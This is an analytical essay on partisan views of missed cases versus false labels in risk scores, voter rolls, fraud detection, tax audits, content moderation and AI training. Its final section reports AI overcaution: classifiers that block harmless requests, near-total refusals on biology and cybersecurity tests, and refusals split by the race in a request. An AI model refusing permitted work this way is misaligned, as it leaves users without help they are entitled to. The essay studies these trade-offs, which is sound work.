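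The department also worried about missed cases. Suppose the police arrest a former prisoner for murder two and a half years after his release, a jury convicts him eight months later, and the court enters judgment three months after that. That is almost three and a half years after his release, so a three-year count of convictions would record him as a success. Counting only returns to federal prison would be worse, because it would leave out anyone serving a state sentence for murder.

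This is the clearest case in the debate of officials in a Republican administration defending a label because the alternative would miss crimes. Their argument is sound but limited, since a longer follow-up would have solved the timing problem if the data had been complete. The department also gave other reasons, including easier comparison with agencies that already counted arrests.

The department conceded more on the facts used to make the forecast, removing a prisoner's age at first arrest or conviction and whether he had surrendered voluntarily to serve his sentence. The Brennan Center had objected that voluntary surrender favored affluent defendants and could affect a man's score as much as completing more than ten programs. Removing both facts made the tool about 1 percent less accurate at predicting recorded failure, which the department accepted to avoid actual or perceived bias.

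The department rejected the criticism that counting violations of supervision was unfair to Black and Hispanic prisoners. Among people released between 2009 and 2015, 7.9 percent of white people, 7.3 percent of Black people and 7.5 percent of Hispanic people had failed only because of such a violation. But this comparison leaves out anyone who had a new arrest as well as a violation, so a group with more arrests will have fewer people left to count. It also doesn't measure how often people in each group broke the rules, so it can't show whether officers treated the same conduct alike.

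The department's main evidence of neutrality has a similar gap, because it cannot show whether PATTERN's scores are too high for one racial group. The department reported the area under the curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen person who failed has a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. For men on the revised general scale, it was 0.80 among white prisoners and 0.78 among Black prisoners, so PATTERN ranked prisoners about equally well within each group. If the department added ten points to every Black prisoner's score, the order within that group would not change and the area would still be 0.78, but many more Black men would cross the threshold into medium or high risk.

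In a review published in December 2021, the department found that the general scale predicted too many failures for Black, Hispanic and Asian prisoners relative to white prisoners, while the violence scale predicted too few for some nonwhite groups. The department compared the scores with recorded failures, so unequal detection could make the actual errors larger. If the police arrest Black people more often for the same drug offenses, the general scale overstates their risk of crime by more than the review found. If arrests miss more of the violence by Black offenders, as in the 16-state study by Fogliato and colleagues, the violence scale understates their risk of violence by more than the review found.

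In 2022, the ACLU again asked the department to count only convictions. Its statement in the National Institute of Justice's *Stakeholder Statements Submitted in Response to the Department of Justice’s Continued Review* (2022) called arrest "a racially-biased proxy for recidivism". It cited the study by Fogliato and colleagues to show that arrests for violence are unreliable too, although the racial gap in that study is in the opposite direction.

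The ACLU also proposed a smaller change, to stop counting returns to prison for technical violations. Missing state data would not prevent this, because the department runs the federal prisons and should know why each person came back.

### The return of cash bail

On August 25, 2025, President Trump signed an order against cashless bail, the release of defendants without payment. The order, *Taking Steps to End Cashless Bail to Protect Americans*, says that police officers have to arrest "the same individuals" again. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Steps to End Cashless Bail* (2025), the attorney general must list the states and cities with cashless bail, and officials must identify federal funds they could withhold from them. A second order directed officials in Washington, D.C., to hold arrested people in federal custody wherever the law allowed.

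In 2025, seven years after President Trump signed the First Step Act, some of his supporters still acknowledged the original case against money bail. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Supports Ending the Abuse of Cashless Bail Policies* (2025) said that cashless bail was first meant to help nonviolent people who could not pay, but that judges and prosecutors had abused it. The evidence that bail reform has increased crime nationally is thin. FindLaw cites a Loyola University report that found no increase in crime after Illinois abolished cash bail, and other studies that found no significant relationship between bail reform and crime rates.

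In September, Senator Tom Cotton proposed going further. His office's *Cotton Introduces Legislation to End Bail for Repeat Violent Criminals* (2025) describes a bill to deny bail to anyone who has been in prison for a violent felony and is then arrested for another felony. The bill replaces the risk score with a simple rule: for people with that record, a new felony arrest is enough to deny bail. Someone arrested by mistake would stay in jail until the case ended.

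Some states moved in the same direction that fall. In October, North Carolina's Democratic governor signed a law that ended cashless release for certain violent crimes and many repeat offenders. In November, Texas voters approved a constitutional amendment that requires judges to deny bail to some people accused of serious violent felonies. Both measures rely more on the charge and the defendant's record than on a statistical forecast.

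The original coalition agreed that too many people were in jail only because they were poor. Risk tools gave conservatives some assurance about safety and gave liberals a way to release more people, and neither side had to say how much crime the records missed. Support on the left fell mainly because of concerns about unequal detection and judges' power to detain. Most opponents on the right talked about dangerous people whom officials had released. The dispute over PATTERN's label followed party lines less closely, since the Brennan Center and the American Conservative Union both objected to counting arrests that led to no conviction. The federal coalition survived that dispute.

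## Whether politics predicts the feared error outside criminal justice

Disputes over parole, bail and prison scores all concern crime, where conservatives have long campaigned on public safety. Evidence from crime alone cannot show whether people on the right fear missed cases in general or only missed criminals. Surveys in which people say directly which error is worse can help, as can evidence from fields such as taxation, where one would expect the left to fear missed cases more than the right does.

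### Which error Americans call worse

In June 2016 the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, asked 2,000 American adults whether it would be worse to have 20,000 innocent people in prison or 20,000 guilty people out of it. According to the institute's *Blackstone's Ratio*, 60 percent said imprisoning the innocent was worse, including 64 percent of Democrats, 60 percent of independents and 55 percent of Republicans.

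That nine-point gap between the parties is smaller than some others in the same data. Among people with only a high school degree, 43 percent thought it worse to leave the guilty free, compared with 27 percent of those with a postgraduate degree. Among Republicans, 52 percent of Donald Trump's earliest supporters were more worried about the guilty going unpunished, while 65 percent of Ted Cruz's were more worried about the innocent.

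A newer poll, YouGov's *Law and Justice* (2026), asked 1,121 adult citizens whether it is worse for a court to find one innocent person guilty or one guilty person not guilty. Among Democrats, 86 percent said convicting the innocent person was worse, compared with 77 percent of Republicans, again a nine-point gap. The gap disappeared when YouGov raised the number of guilty people who go free to two. When the number was ten, as in Blackstone's maxim, 53 percent of Democrats and 48 percent of Republicans still thought the single wrongful conviction was worse. The difference was somewhat larger by 2024 vote, with 61 percent of Kamala Harris's voters and 51 percent of Trump's giving that answer.

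Neither survey asked about arrest records. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Arrest and Release Attitudes* (2018) came closer by asking whether people agreed that those who get arrested are usually guilty, so the system should treat them more like criminals than innocent citizens while they await trial. Few people in either party agreed.

| Survey | Opinion | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) | Gap (points) |
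|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cato Institute | 20,000 innocent people in prison is worse than 20,000 guilty people free | 64 | 55 | 9 |
| YouGov | One wrongful conviction is worse than one wrongful acquittal | 86 | 77 | 9 |
| YouGov | One wrongful conviction is worse than two wrongful acquittals | 64 | 65 | 1 |
| YouGov | One wrongful conviction is worse than ten wrongful acquittals | 53 | 48 | 5 |
| Pew Charitable Trusts | People who get arrested are usually guilty | 11 | 16 | 5 |
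| YouGov | Crime has gone up over the last few years | 43 | 61 | 18 |
| YouGov | Police often or sometimes lie when testifying in court | 67 | 34 | 33 |
| YouGov | The United States imprisons too many people | 63 | 20 | 43 |

The parties disagree much more about how the justice system works than about which of its errors is worse. A Democrat and a Republican who both hate wrongful convictions can read the same arrest file differently if only one thinks police often lie.

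Cato and YouGov made people choose between the two errors. When researchers also let people answer that both are equally bad, most do. Garrett and Mitchell's *Error Aversions and Due Process* (2023) drew on national surveys of more than 12,000 people. The Wilson Center for Science and Justice's *Beyond Protecting the Innocent* reports that 63 percent of them rated the errors equally harmful, including majorities of Democrats, Republicans and independents. At least half did so whether the crime was rape, vehicular manslaughter or drunk driving. The wording of the question matters a great deal. Bastian's *Aversion to Error* notes that 75 percent say convicting the innocent is worse in the General Social Survey, which has asked a forced-choice version since 1985.

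In Garrett and Mitchell's experiments, mock jurors who rated wrongful convictions and wrongful acquittals as equally bad, or wrongful acquittals as worse, were more likely to convict than those who rated wrongful convictions as worse. The answer "equal" therefore goes along with differences in judgment, although some people probably pick it because it is a comfortable middle answer.

These answers are also relevant to the choice between arrests and convictions as a proxy label. In the earlier example of 1,000 released prisoners, convictions were the better label only for someone who thought one false label was worse than about nine missed cases. Anyone who rates the errors as equal should prefer to count arrests. The people who told YouGov that one wrongful conviction is worse than ten wrongful acquittals should prefer convictions, at least if they feel as strongly about a wrongful arrest.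 They make up about half of each party, so a vote on the label would show more disagreement within the parties than between them.

Ideology still has some effect. In *Preferences for Criminal Justice Error Types*, Givati (2019) found that ideology, education, race, gender and concern about crime all shape which error Americans prefer to risk, and confirmed the findings with data from 22 countries. In the American polls, however, the effect of party is too small to predict a person's answer with much confidence.

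### Double registrations and double votes

Election officials who look for fraud face the same two errors as a parole board. They cannot directly observe whether someone votes twice in one election, for example, so they look for registrations in different states with the same name and date of birth. They can miss a double voter, whose extra vote dilutes the votes of everyone who followed the rules, or wrongly flag a lawful voter, who may then lose their registration.

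Matches are common even when nobody cheats. Suppose 1,000 voters named John Smith were born in 1970. About one in 365 of their 499,500 possible pairs will share a birthday by chance, which produces almost 1,400 matches. Nationwide, about three million pairs of voting records from 2012 had the same first name, last name and date of birth.

*One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) estimated how many matches to expect by chance and subtracted that number from the matches observed. The remainder implied that about one in 4,000 voters had voted twice. Even this estimate may be too high, because poll workers sometimes mark the wrong person as having voted. If they had done this for 1.3 percent of registrations, the mistakes would explain all of the apparent double votes.

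Goel and colleagues also obtained data from the Interstate Crosscheck Program, in which states compared their voter rolls. These files showed whether the last four digits of the Social Security numbers matched, so the researchers could identify people who actually had two registrations. They found roughly 26,000 such pairs of registrations. Fewer than 10 of the pairs had both been used to vote, while in more than 2,500 only the older registration had been used.

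Indiana had told its officials to cancel a registration when someone with the same name and birth date had registered more recently in another state. Goel and colleagues calculated that such a rule would cancel more than 300 registrations used to cast apparently lawful votes for every double vote it prevented. Someone who supported the rule on these figures would have to consider one double vote worse than 300 obstructed lawful ones. Some of those voters might register again in time, and the rule would then obstruct fewer lawful votes.

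Critics answer that voter fraud is hard to detect, as the Stanford Policy Lab's *One Person, One Vote* acknowledges. But even if there were ten times as many double votes among these pairs, the rule would still cancel about 30 useful registrations for each double vote it stopped. Fraud committed under a different name or birth date would not help the case for the rule, because the matching would not find it.

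On voting, the parties take the sides that the simple claim predicts. In *The Double Voting Problem*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, von Spakovsky and Blair (2020) said that fraud and administrative errors should not dilute or steal citizens' votes. They described the foundation's database of almost 1,300 fraud cases as only a sample. The ACLU (2025) published an expert report against New Hampshire's H.B. 1569, which requires proof of citizenship to register to vote. The report concluded that the law was much more likely to block legitimate votes than to stop illegal ones, though it noted that the state had just charged an alleged noncitizen with voting in three elections. Republicans generally share the Heritage Foundation's concern, and Democrats generally share the ACLU's.

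### Fraud findings without a human reviewer

In benefit fraud detection, a missed case costs taxpayers money, and a false label can take away a poor family's income. One would expect the right to worry about missed cases and the left about false labels. The dispute in Michigan began roughly this way.

In October 2013, under the Republican governor Rick Snyder, Michigan's unemployment agency started using software called MiDAS. It compared what claimants and their employers had reported, and could accuse a person of fraud without any agency employee reviewing the case. Some errors arose because the software could spread earnings reported for a three-month period evenly over every week. Someone who worked in January, lost the job and claimed benefits in March would then appear to have been working while on benefits. The state demanded repayment and added a penalty of up to four times the amount.

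The agency later reviewed 22,427 of the fully automated findings and reversed about 93 percent. Sander Levin, a Democratic congressman from the state, had pressed for a review. But the parties mostly stopped disagreeing once the error rate was public, and in December 2017 Snyder signed a bipartisan package of bills to protect claimants. The review covered only people the software had flagged for fraud, so it did not measure how much fraud MiDAS had missed.

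The Dutch childcare benefits scandal fits party lines less well. The tax authority wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud and often demanded that they repay years of benefits because of a small paperwork mistake. Parties of the left and right had supported strict enforcement. The two members of parliament who did most to expose the scandal were Renske Leijten of the Socialist Party and Pieter Omtzigt, a Christian Democrat whose party belonged to the governing coalition. When the government resigned over it in January 2021, the Labour leader, Lodewijk Asscher, had already stepped down because of his earlier role as social affairs minister. His left-wing party had thus helped run a system that falsely labelled large numbers of low-income families.

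### The poor, the rich and the tax auditor

Taxes are a better test because many rich people benefit from weak enforcement. People on the left who complain that auditors miss too much evasion by the wealthy are continuing Sutherland's argument about business crime. Nonprofit Quarterly's *Looking for Tax Money in All the Wrong Places* cites a finding that audit rates for millionaires fell by 61 percent between 2010 and 2018. The article also says that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits Black taxpayers too often.

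The evidence for the second complaint comes from *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024), which examined about 148 million tax returns and 780,000 audits, mainly for 2014. The IRS does not record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighborhoods and calculated limits on how far errors in those estimates could change the result. Black taxpayers were 2.9 to 4.7 times as likely as other taxpayers to be audited.

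Much of the difference arose among people who claimed the Earned Income Tax Credit, a payment to low-income workers. Black claimants were audited more often than other claimants who had underreported similar amounts of tax. This counts as unequal detection only if "conduct" means the total tax a person failed to report.

The IRS had chosen a narrower target in its main audit program for these claimants, looking for people who had claimed too much in credits. Black claimants did make more errors of this kind, often because they did not meet the legal requirements for claiming a child. But the largest amounts of unpaid tax were owed by people who had hidden so much business income that they seemed poor enough for the credit, and these people were disproportionately not Black.

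Elzayn and colleagues simulated what would happen if the IRS audited the same number of claimants but looked for the most unreported tax of any kind. Black claimants would face fewer audits than others, and the agency would find more unpaid tax. Each audit would cost more, because checking a business takes longer than checking whether a child qualifies. The choice of target therefore determined which group faced more audits, and neither target required anyone to consider race.

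This study had an outside check on the records, which research on arrests lacks. The IRS audits a random sample of taxpayers almost line by line, and Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 of these audits to see what ordinary audits miss.

Ordinary audits can also produce false labels. The IRS conducts about 70 percent of them by mail and usually disallows the claim if the taxpayer does not reply in time. The file then shows an improper claim, even if the family qualified and the letter went to an old address. Such errors probably most affect people with low incomes, who have more trouble understanding the notices and getting help.

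Republicans have been more hostile to IRS enforcement. In 2022 Democrats in Congress gave the agency about $80 billion in extra funding over ten years, with no Republican votes. The following January, House Republicans voted to take most of it back, arguing that auditors would harass ordinary families and small businesses. On tax, the party usually associated with law and order worries about pursuing innocent people, while many on the left want more investigation. The left's two complaints are compatible because they concern different taxpayers.

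### False headlines and suspended accounts

The parties also switch which error they fear when the issue is online speech. A platform that misses false or abusive posts exposes its users to them, while one that wrongly labels a post as misinformation silences its author. Democrats have generally asked platforms to remove more posts, and Republicans have accused the platforms of censorship.

*Partisan conflict over content moderation is more than disagreement about facts* (Appel, Pan and Roberts, 2023) reports a summer 2021 test of three possible reasons why the parties disagree about removing false posts. The parties might disagree about which posts are false (a "fact gap"), people might want to keep false posts that help their own party ("party promotion"), or the parties might differ about whether platforms should remove false posts at all (a "preference gap").

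The 1,120 participants, all Democrats or Republicans, each saw two political headlines, one favorable to each side, and were told that fact-checkers had established both as false. They then said whether the platform should remove each headline and whether removing it would be censorship.

| Response to a false headline | Democrats (%) | Republicans (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The platform should remove it | 69 | 34 |
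| Removing it would be censorship | 29 | 65 |
| Would report it as harmful | 49 | 27 |

Disagreement about facts explained little of the partisan gap in support for removal. Despite the warning, people rated about a fifth of the headlines as accurate, and they were more likely to believe those that favored their own side. But among people who agreed that a headline was false, Appel and colleagues found that Democrats were still nearly twice as likely as Republicans to want it removed.

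Party promotion played a smaller part. Democrats supported removing 75 percent of the false headlines that hurt their party and 64 percent of those that helped it. Republicans supported removing 34 percent of each kind.

The researchers told everyone in this experiment that the posts were false, so the dispute was over what a platform should do with false posts and not, strictly speaking, over label error. Republican opposition to removal therefore cannot be only a fear that moderators will mistake true posts for false ones.

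Complaints about whom the platforms punish do concern label error. In 2024 JD Vance, then the Republican candidate for vice president, treated the higher suspension rate of conservatives as evidence of political bias, according to Reason. Mosleh, Yang and colleagues (2024) offered another explanation in *Differences in misinformation sharing can lead to politically asymmetric sanctions*. They studied 9,000 politically active Twitter users during the 2020 election. Tech Policy Press' *New studies shed light on misinformation news consumption and content moderation* reports that accounts that had shared #Trump2020 were 4.4 times as likely to be suspended later as those that had shared #VoteBidenHarris2020.

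The Trump supporters had also shared many more links to untrustworthy news sites. Slashdot's *Social Media Sanctions Hit Conservatives More, But Due to Content Sharing* notes that the difference remained when panels made up only of Republicans rated the sites, so it did not depend on liberals deciding which sites to distrust. A platform could therefore suspend more conservatives even if it punished everyone for the same behavior. Twitter's moderators could also have been biased.

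A later study relied on users' judgment instead of the platform's. *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation* (Renault, Mosleh and Rand, 2025) used Community Notes, a program on X (formerly Twitter) that labels a post as misleading when a diverse group of users agrees that it is. The study found 2.3 times as many labeled posts by Republicans as by Democrats. This makes bias among professional fact-checkers a less likely explanation. The count still depends on which posts users check, so it does not rule out unequal detection.

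The two sides in this dispute have swapped the arguments they use about arrests. Conservatives cite unequal punishment as evidence of bias, as civil-rights groups do when they criticize the police. Researchers reply that the groups being compared behaved differently, which is how the Daily Caller News Foundation defended COMPAS.

### Three explanations

The claim that the right fears missed cases and the left fears false labels holds for voter rolls and, less neatly, for benefit fraud, but it fails for taxes and online speech.

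| Field | People harmed by a missed case | People harmed by a false label | Who mainly stresses missed cases | Who mainly stresses false labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voter rolls | Lawful voters, whose votes count for less | Lawful voters who lose their registration | Republicans | Democrats |
| Benefit fraud | Taxpayers | Claimants who lose income | Republicans in Michigan; both left and right in the Netherlands | Democrats in Michigan at first, later both parties |
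| Tax audits | People who pay what they owe | Honest taxpayers who lose refunds or face penalties | Democrats, about the rich | Republicans, about families and small businesses; the left, about poor and Black claimants |
| Online speech | People misled or abused | Users whose posts the platform removes | Democrats | Republicans |

One explanation for the whole pattern is that people fear the error that harms those they identify with or speak for. This would allow a Democrat to ask the IRS to pursue millionaires and leave poor families alone, and a Republican to want strict checks on voters but not on small businesses. But whom each party defends is partly inferred from its positions, so the explanation is easy to fit to almost any dispute after the fact. The fields in the table are also weak evidence on their own, because taxes and speech are obvious places to look for a reversal.

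The explanation that people mainly want to protect their own side fails most clearly in the experiment by Appel and colleagues, where Republicans were no more willing to remove lies that hurt Republicans than other lies. They may still have been protecting their side if they were thinking about the whole policy rather than the headline in front of them. If platforms suspend conservatives more often, for whatever reason, then any strict policy will hurt Republicans more. Appel and colleagues mention that Republicans may see moderation as aimed at them, but did not test this. The Dutch case also fits the explanation poorly, since Labour took part in strict enforcement against people whom a left-wing party would normally defend.

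The parties do not stay on the same side when the subject changes from criminal justice to taxes or online speech. Democrats were slightly more worried than Republicans about convicting the innocent, yet they were twice as willing to remove posts. This is evidence against a rival explanation based on temperament. In that explanation, some people are cautious by nature and would rather accuse too many than miss anyone, others are lenient, and the two types have sorted into different parties. Each party would then stay on the same side in every field.

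Change over time is also hard to explain by a fixed temperament. Appel and colleagues cite a 2009 study by Nicole Lindner and Brian Nosek that found Democrats supported protecting free speech more strongly than Republicans did. Party leaders have emphasized free speech at different times and on different subjects, and voters may have followed them.

Individuals seem to have leanings of this kind, even if parties do not. In Cato's survey, people who thought it worse to let the guilty go free were about 15 to 30 percentage points more likely to support police stops and searches without a warrant. But these leanings may not carry over to many other decisions. In newer research by Garrett, Mitchell and two colleagues, people's views of the two errors affected whether they would identify a suspect as an eyewitness, but had little to do with whether they would call the police about a stranger trying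 a door at night. If the attitude does not carry over between those two decisions, it is unlikely to determine someone's opinions on tax audits.

In *Resolving content moderation dilemmas between free speech and harmful misinformation*, Kozyreva, Herzog and colleagues (2023) asked 2,564 people about posts that denied the Holocaust, climate change or an election result, or that opposed vaccination. People were more willing to remove a post when its consequences were severe. The parties were divided on all four subjects, but respondents overall weighed the harm in each case as well as following a general preference.

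The remaining explanation is that people care about both errors but disagree about how often each one occurs. This explains the polls well, since the parties are close on values but far apart on whether the police lie. It also fits the dispute over voter rolls. Goel and colleagues argue that people's beliefs about the amount of fraud shape how they balance security against access. In Michigan, people agreed after the error rate was measured at 93 percent.

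Different beliefs about the facts do not fully explain the disagreement, at least for false headlines. Appel and colleagues found that people who accepted the same facts still wanted different policies. Beliefs about how common an error is may also result from party loyalty as much as they cause disagreement. Democrats and Republicans both found false headlines more believable when the headlines favored their own side, and they may judge reports of voter fraud or police misconduct in the same way. People who already sympathize with those an error harms are likely to hear more about it and to think it common.

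Disagreement about how often errors occur probably explains more of the dispute over crime, voting and benefits than a difference in values does, and better measurement might reduce that disagreement. Sympathy for the people harmed explains the reversal on taxes better than the psychological account does. Neither explanation is enough for online speech, because much of the disagreement there is about whether removing content is a proper remedy.

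People may also overestimate how much they disagree. Solomon, Hall and colleagues (2024) found in *Illusory interparty disagreement* that Democrats and Republicans largely agree about which hate speech to censor but do not know it. Someone who assumes that the other party has opposite values may never ask whether the dispute is instead about how often each error happens.

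## Agreeing on labels and objectives for AI systems, 2020–2026

### How ratings and rules become an objective

Developers of chatbots also have to weigh missed cases against false labels, because they turn people's judgments of good and bad answers into a model's objective. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a large collection of text, which does little to make safe answers more likely than dangerous ones. The best-known way to change this is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters pick the better of two replies to the same request, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The developer then adjusts the language model until it tends to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

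The raters' choices are a proxy label for whatever the developer hoped they would recognize, such as a reply that is true, useful and harmless. Raters often disagree about which reply that is. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, used this method for its InstructGPT models in 2022, its roughly 40 contractors agreed with one another about 73 percent of the time.

Reward models usually assume that the share of raters who prefer reply A to reply B depends only on the difference, *D*, between the two replies' scores:

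share preferring A = 1 / (1 + exp(−*D*))

Suppose a user asks for a joke about immigrants. Reply A declines and reply B tells the joke, and 90 percent of liberal raters but only 30 percent of conservative raters prefer A. In a pool with three liberals for every conservative, 75 percent of raters prefer A and *D* is about 1.1. In an evenly divided pool, the share falls to 60 percent and *D* to 0.4. With three conservatives for every liberal, the share is 45 percent and *D* is −0.2, so training now favors telling the joke, even though no rater has changed their mind.

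Developers also use written rules in training. A grading model compares replies with the rules, and training rewards the replies that fit them better. Anthropic published some of the rules for its Claude models in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). In one of them, the model aims to answer so that nobody could identify it "as being a conservative nor liberal". Outsiders can inspect a list of rules more easily than thousands of separate ratings, but somebody has to choose the rules, and the grading model can misapply them.

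Raters and grading models can both make either kind of label error. They miss a case when they mark a harmful reply as acceptable, such as confident medical advice that includes a dangerous dose. They give a false label when they mark a harmless reply as harmful, as a hurried rater might do with instructions for killing a frozen computer program. A model trained on enough missed cases will give dangerous answers, and one trained on enough false labels will refuse ordinary requests.

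In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Smith and colleagues asked politically diverse participants in two online studies to rate posts for toxicity. Participants who were more conservative, or who scored high on a scale of racist beliefs, were less likely to call anti-Black posts toxic but more likely to call posts in African American English toxic. If the labels are meant to identify hostility toward a racial group, these raters missed more cases among the anti-Black posts and wrongly flagged more posts in African American English.

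This evidence is more direct than most in the dispute over label errors because the researchers measured the raters' politics instead of inferring it. It does not support a simple contrast between a strict side and a lenient one. The studies found only associations, so they do not show that political beliefs caused the ratings.

### What a stricter rule costs

Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 requests, of which 500 are harmful. Its refusal rule blocks 400 of the harmful requests and wrongly blocks 285 of the other 9,500. A stricter rule would block 450 harmful requests and wrongly block 570 others. If everyone agrees which requests are harmful, the stricter rule stops 50 more of them but makes 285 more wrong refusals. It is better only if missing a harmful request is more than 5.7 times (285/50) as bad as a wrong refusal.

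Critics may disagree about the numbers in this calculation, such as how many requests are harmful. The table holds each rule's accuracy fixed. The stricter rule catches 90 percent of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 6 percent of harmless ones, while the looser rule catches 80 percent and wrongly blocks 3 percent.

| Harmful requests out of 10,000 | Extra harmful requests caught | Extra wrong refusals | Wrong refusals per extra catch |
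|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 297 | 29.7 |
| 500 | 50 | 285 | 5.7 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 270 | 2.7 |

Two people who both think a miss is ten times as bad as a wrong refusal will disagree about the stricter rule if one expects 100 harmful requests and the other expects 500. They could settle this by checking a random sample of requests.

Critics may also disagree about the labels. The stricter rule blocks 335 more requests than the original, and the company has labeled 50 of them harmful. One critic reads all 335 and counts 145 as harmful, which lowers the number of wrong refusals for each harmful request blocked to 1.3. Another counts only 25 and gets 12.4. Evidence can narrow this gap too, at least where the critics disagree about facts, such as whether a set of chemical instructions would work. It is less useful when they disagree about what "harmful" means.

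The critics may accept the same counts and still disagree about how much worse a miss is than a wrong refusal. If one thinks a miss is as bad as three wrong refusals and the other thinks it is as bad as twenty, a larger sample will not resolve their disagreement. Research can show what tends to follow a miss or a refusal, such as whether a refused student finds the answer elsewhere, but not how many wrong refusals of students are as bad as helping one person with a crime.

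The ratio also depends on the subject, since a recipe for a pathogen can do far more damage than a crude joke. Developers act on this difference. In 2026 Anthropic released the model Fable 5 with a classifier, a separate model that screens requests, to block dangerous questions about biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5’s biology safeguards*, the company set the classifier to also block a "safety margin" of requests that were very likely harmless. Anthropic sent blocked requests to a less capable model, and it later narrowed the range of requests it blocked.

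For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model had become more capable in that field. The company acknowledged that its filters would still block some harmless uses, though fewer than at Fable 5's launch.

According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of its questions on biology and cybersecurity. The evaluators who run Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported refusals on about 35 percent of tasks. Test questions written by researchers can't be used to measure how many dangerous requests the filter stopped, and a critic would need that number as well to judge the margin. Anthropic assessed both kinds of error in its safety report on another model, Opus 5, and said that the model handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest rates of over-refusal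 among recent models.

### The "woke AI" order

In July 2025 President Trump signed an order on political bias in the AI models that the federal government buys. ETO AGORA's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) summarizes the order's two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Agencies may buy only language models that follow these principles, and developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgments into a model's answers. The order allows exceptions for national security systems and does not regulate what companies sell to the public.

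In *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), the Republican administration called diversity, equity and inclusion "one of the most pervasive and destructive" of the ideologies it objected to. One of its examples was a model that refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but accepted the same request for other races. This complaint about wrong refusals fits the way Republicans have criticized social media platforms for removing posts.

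People on the left could accept both principles and still object that an order naming a single ideology is not neutral. Graders also still have to label individual replies. To mark a reply about policing as neutral or biased, a grader needs to know which facts a neutral reply would include, and the parties disagree about those facts. Even so, the order gave developers a commercial reason to measure bias. Fortune (2025) reported that AI companies had to adapt to the purchasing rules when complaints about bias could threaten their business.

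### Testing for even-handedness

That fall, OpenAI and Anthropic each published a test of political bias. *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes OpenAI's, which has about 500 questions on 100 topics. Each topic's question comes in five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A grading model checks replies for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, offering political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. GPT-5 scored about 30 percent better than the company's earlier models. Charged liberal questions made replies less neutral than charged conservative ones did.

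OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT replies showed signs of political bias. That total includes replies about recipes, computer code and other nonpolitical subjects. If one reply in 100 concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that up to 1 percent of political replies were biased.

Anthropic's test consists of 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay supporting a Democratic health policy and one for an essay supporting a Republican one. A Claude model judged whether the two replies had similar depth, engagement and evidence. It rated Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro even-handed in 97 percent of pairs, xAI's Grok 4 in 96 percent, two Claude models in 95 and 94 percent, GPT-5 in 89 percent and Meta's Llama 4 in 66 percent. GPT-5 was the best OpenAI model on OpenAI's test but came fifth out of six on Anthropic's.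 The companies had defined bias differently, and Anthropic tested GPT-5 without a system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation.

To check the grading, Anthropic had GPT-5 judge some of the same replies. The two models agreed on 92 percent of pairs, compared with 85 percent for human graders in a similar test. Consistent grading is useful, but two models that learned from similar human ratings may share mistakes. The disagreements also reveal a problem with the definition. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes pairs that GPT-5 sometimes rated as even-handed even though one reply sounded helpful and neutral but did not do what the user had asked. Those ratings are errors only if an evasive answer counts as bias.

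Treating both sides equally is also different from being accurate. If one request in a pair depends on a false claim, two equally persuasive essays will score high for even-handedness, even though one misleads its reader. Anthropic lists factual accuracy as a separate goal and acknowledges that political bias has no agreed definition.

Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) describes an experiment in which the research studio Convovo told two models to name one candidate, without hedging, in each of nearly 500 races in that year's American midterm elections. Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92 percent of its answers, and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97 percent. GPT picked the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts, so local politics did not explain its choices. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used an interface for software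 developers, and that this does not reflect what people see in ChatGPT.

Before Sweden's election, a team led by Chalmers University of Technology gave six AI models ordinary writing tasks on 107 political issues and analyzed about 148,000 of the resulting texts (*Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground*, 2026). Most of the models' texts fell near the middle of Swedish politics, and GPT's were mostly neutral. Grok's were farther from the middle, especially on migration, crime and gender.

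The two results for GPT could both be right even if the tests had covered the same country, because developers train models to avoid taking sides and Convovo's instructions did not allow that. Critics who want a chatbot to keep opinions out of its answers will care more about the Swedish result, while those who fear that a hidden leaning affects which facts it selects will care more about Convovo's. These critics disagree about what to measure, so a more accurate version of either test would not settle the disagreement.

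Anthropic's even-handedness scores have continued to rise. In October 2026 the company reported 99 percent for three newer Claude models, according to *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article by the automated news site The Stochastic Parrot. The site found no statement of how many prompt pairs Anthropic had used or which model had graded them, and a critic would need to know both to judge how much the improvement means.

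### Five ways to reach agreement

Critics on opposing sides could start by asking developers to publish both error rates for each group of users and each subject. For instance, a company might report that it refuses 2 percent of harmless questions from a liberal point of view and 4 percent from a conservative one, along with the harmful requests it misses from each side. Michigan's experience is somewhat encouraging, because the parties mostly stopped arguing about the state's fraud software after a review exposed its errors. But those reviewers could check a claimant's earnings. No similar record shows whether a joke is hateful, so critics who distrust the labels will also distrust the error rates. If one group sends more harmful requests than another, an imperfect filter also cannot meet both of the fairness standards from the COMPAS dispute.

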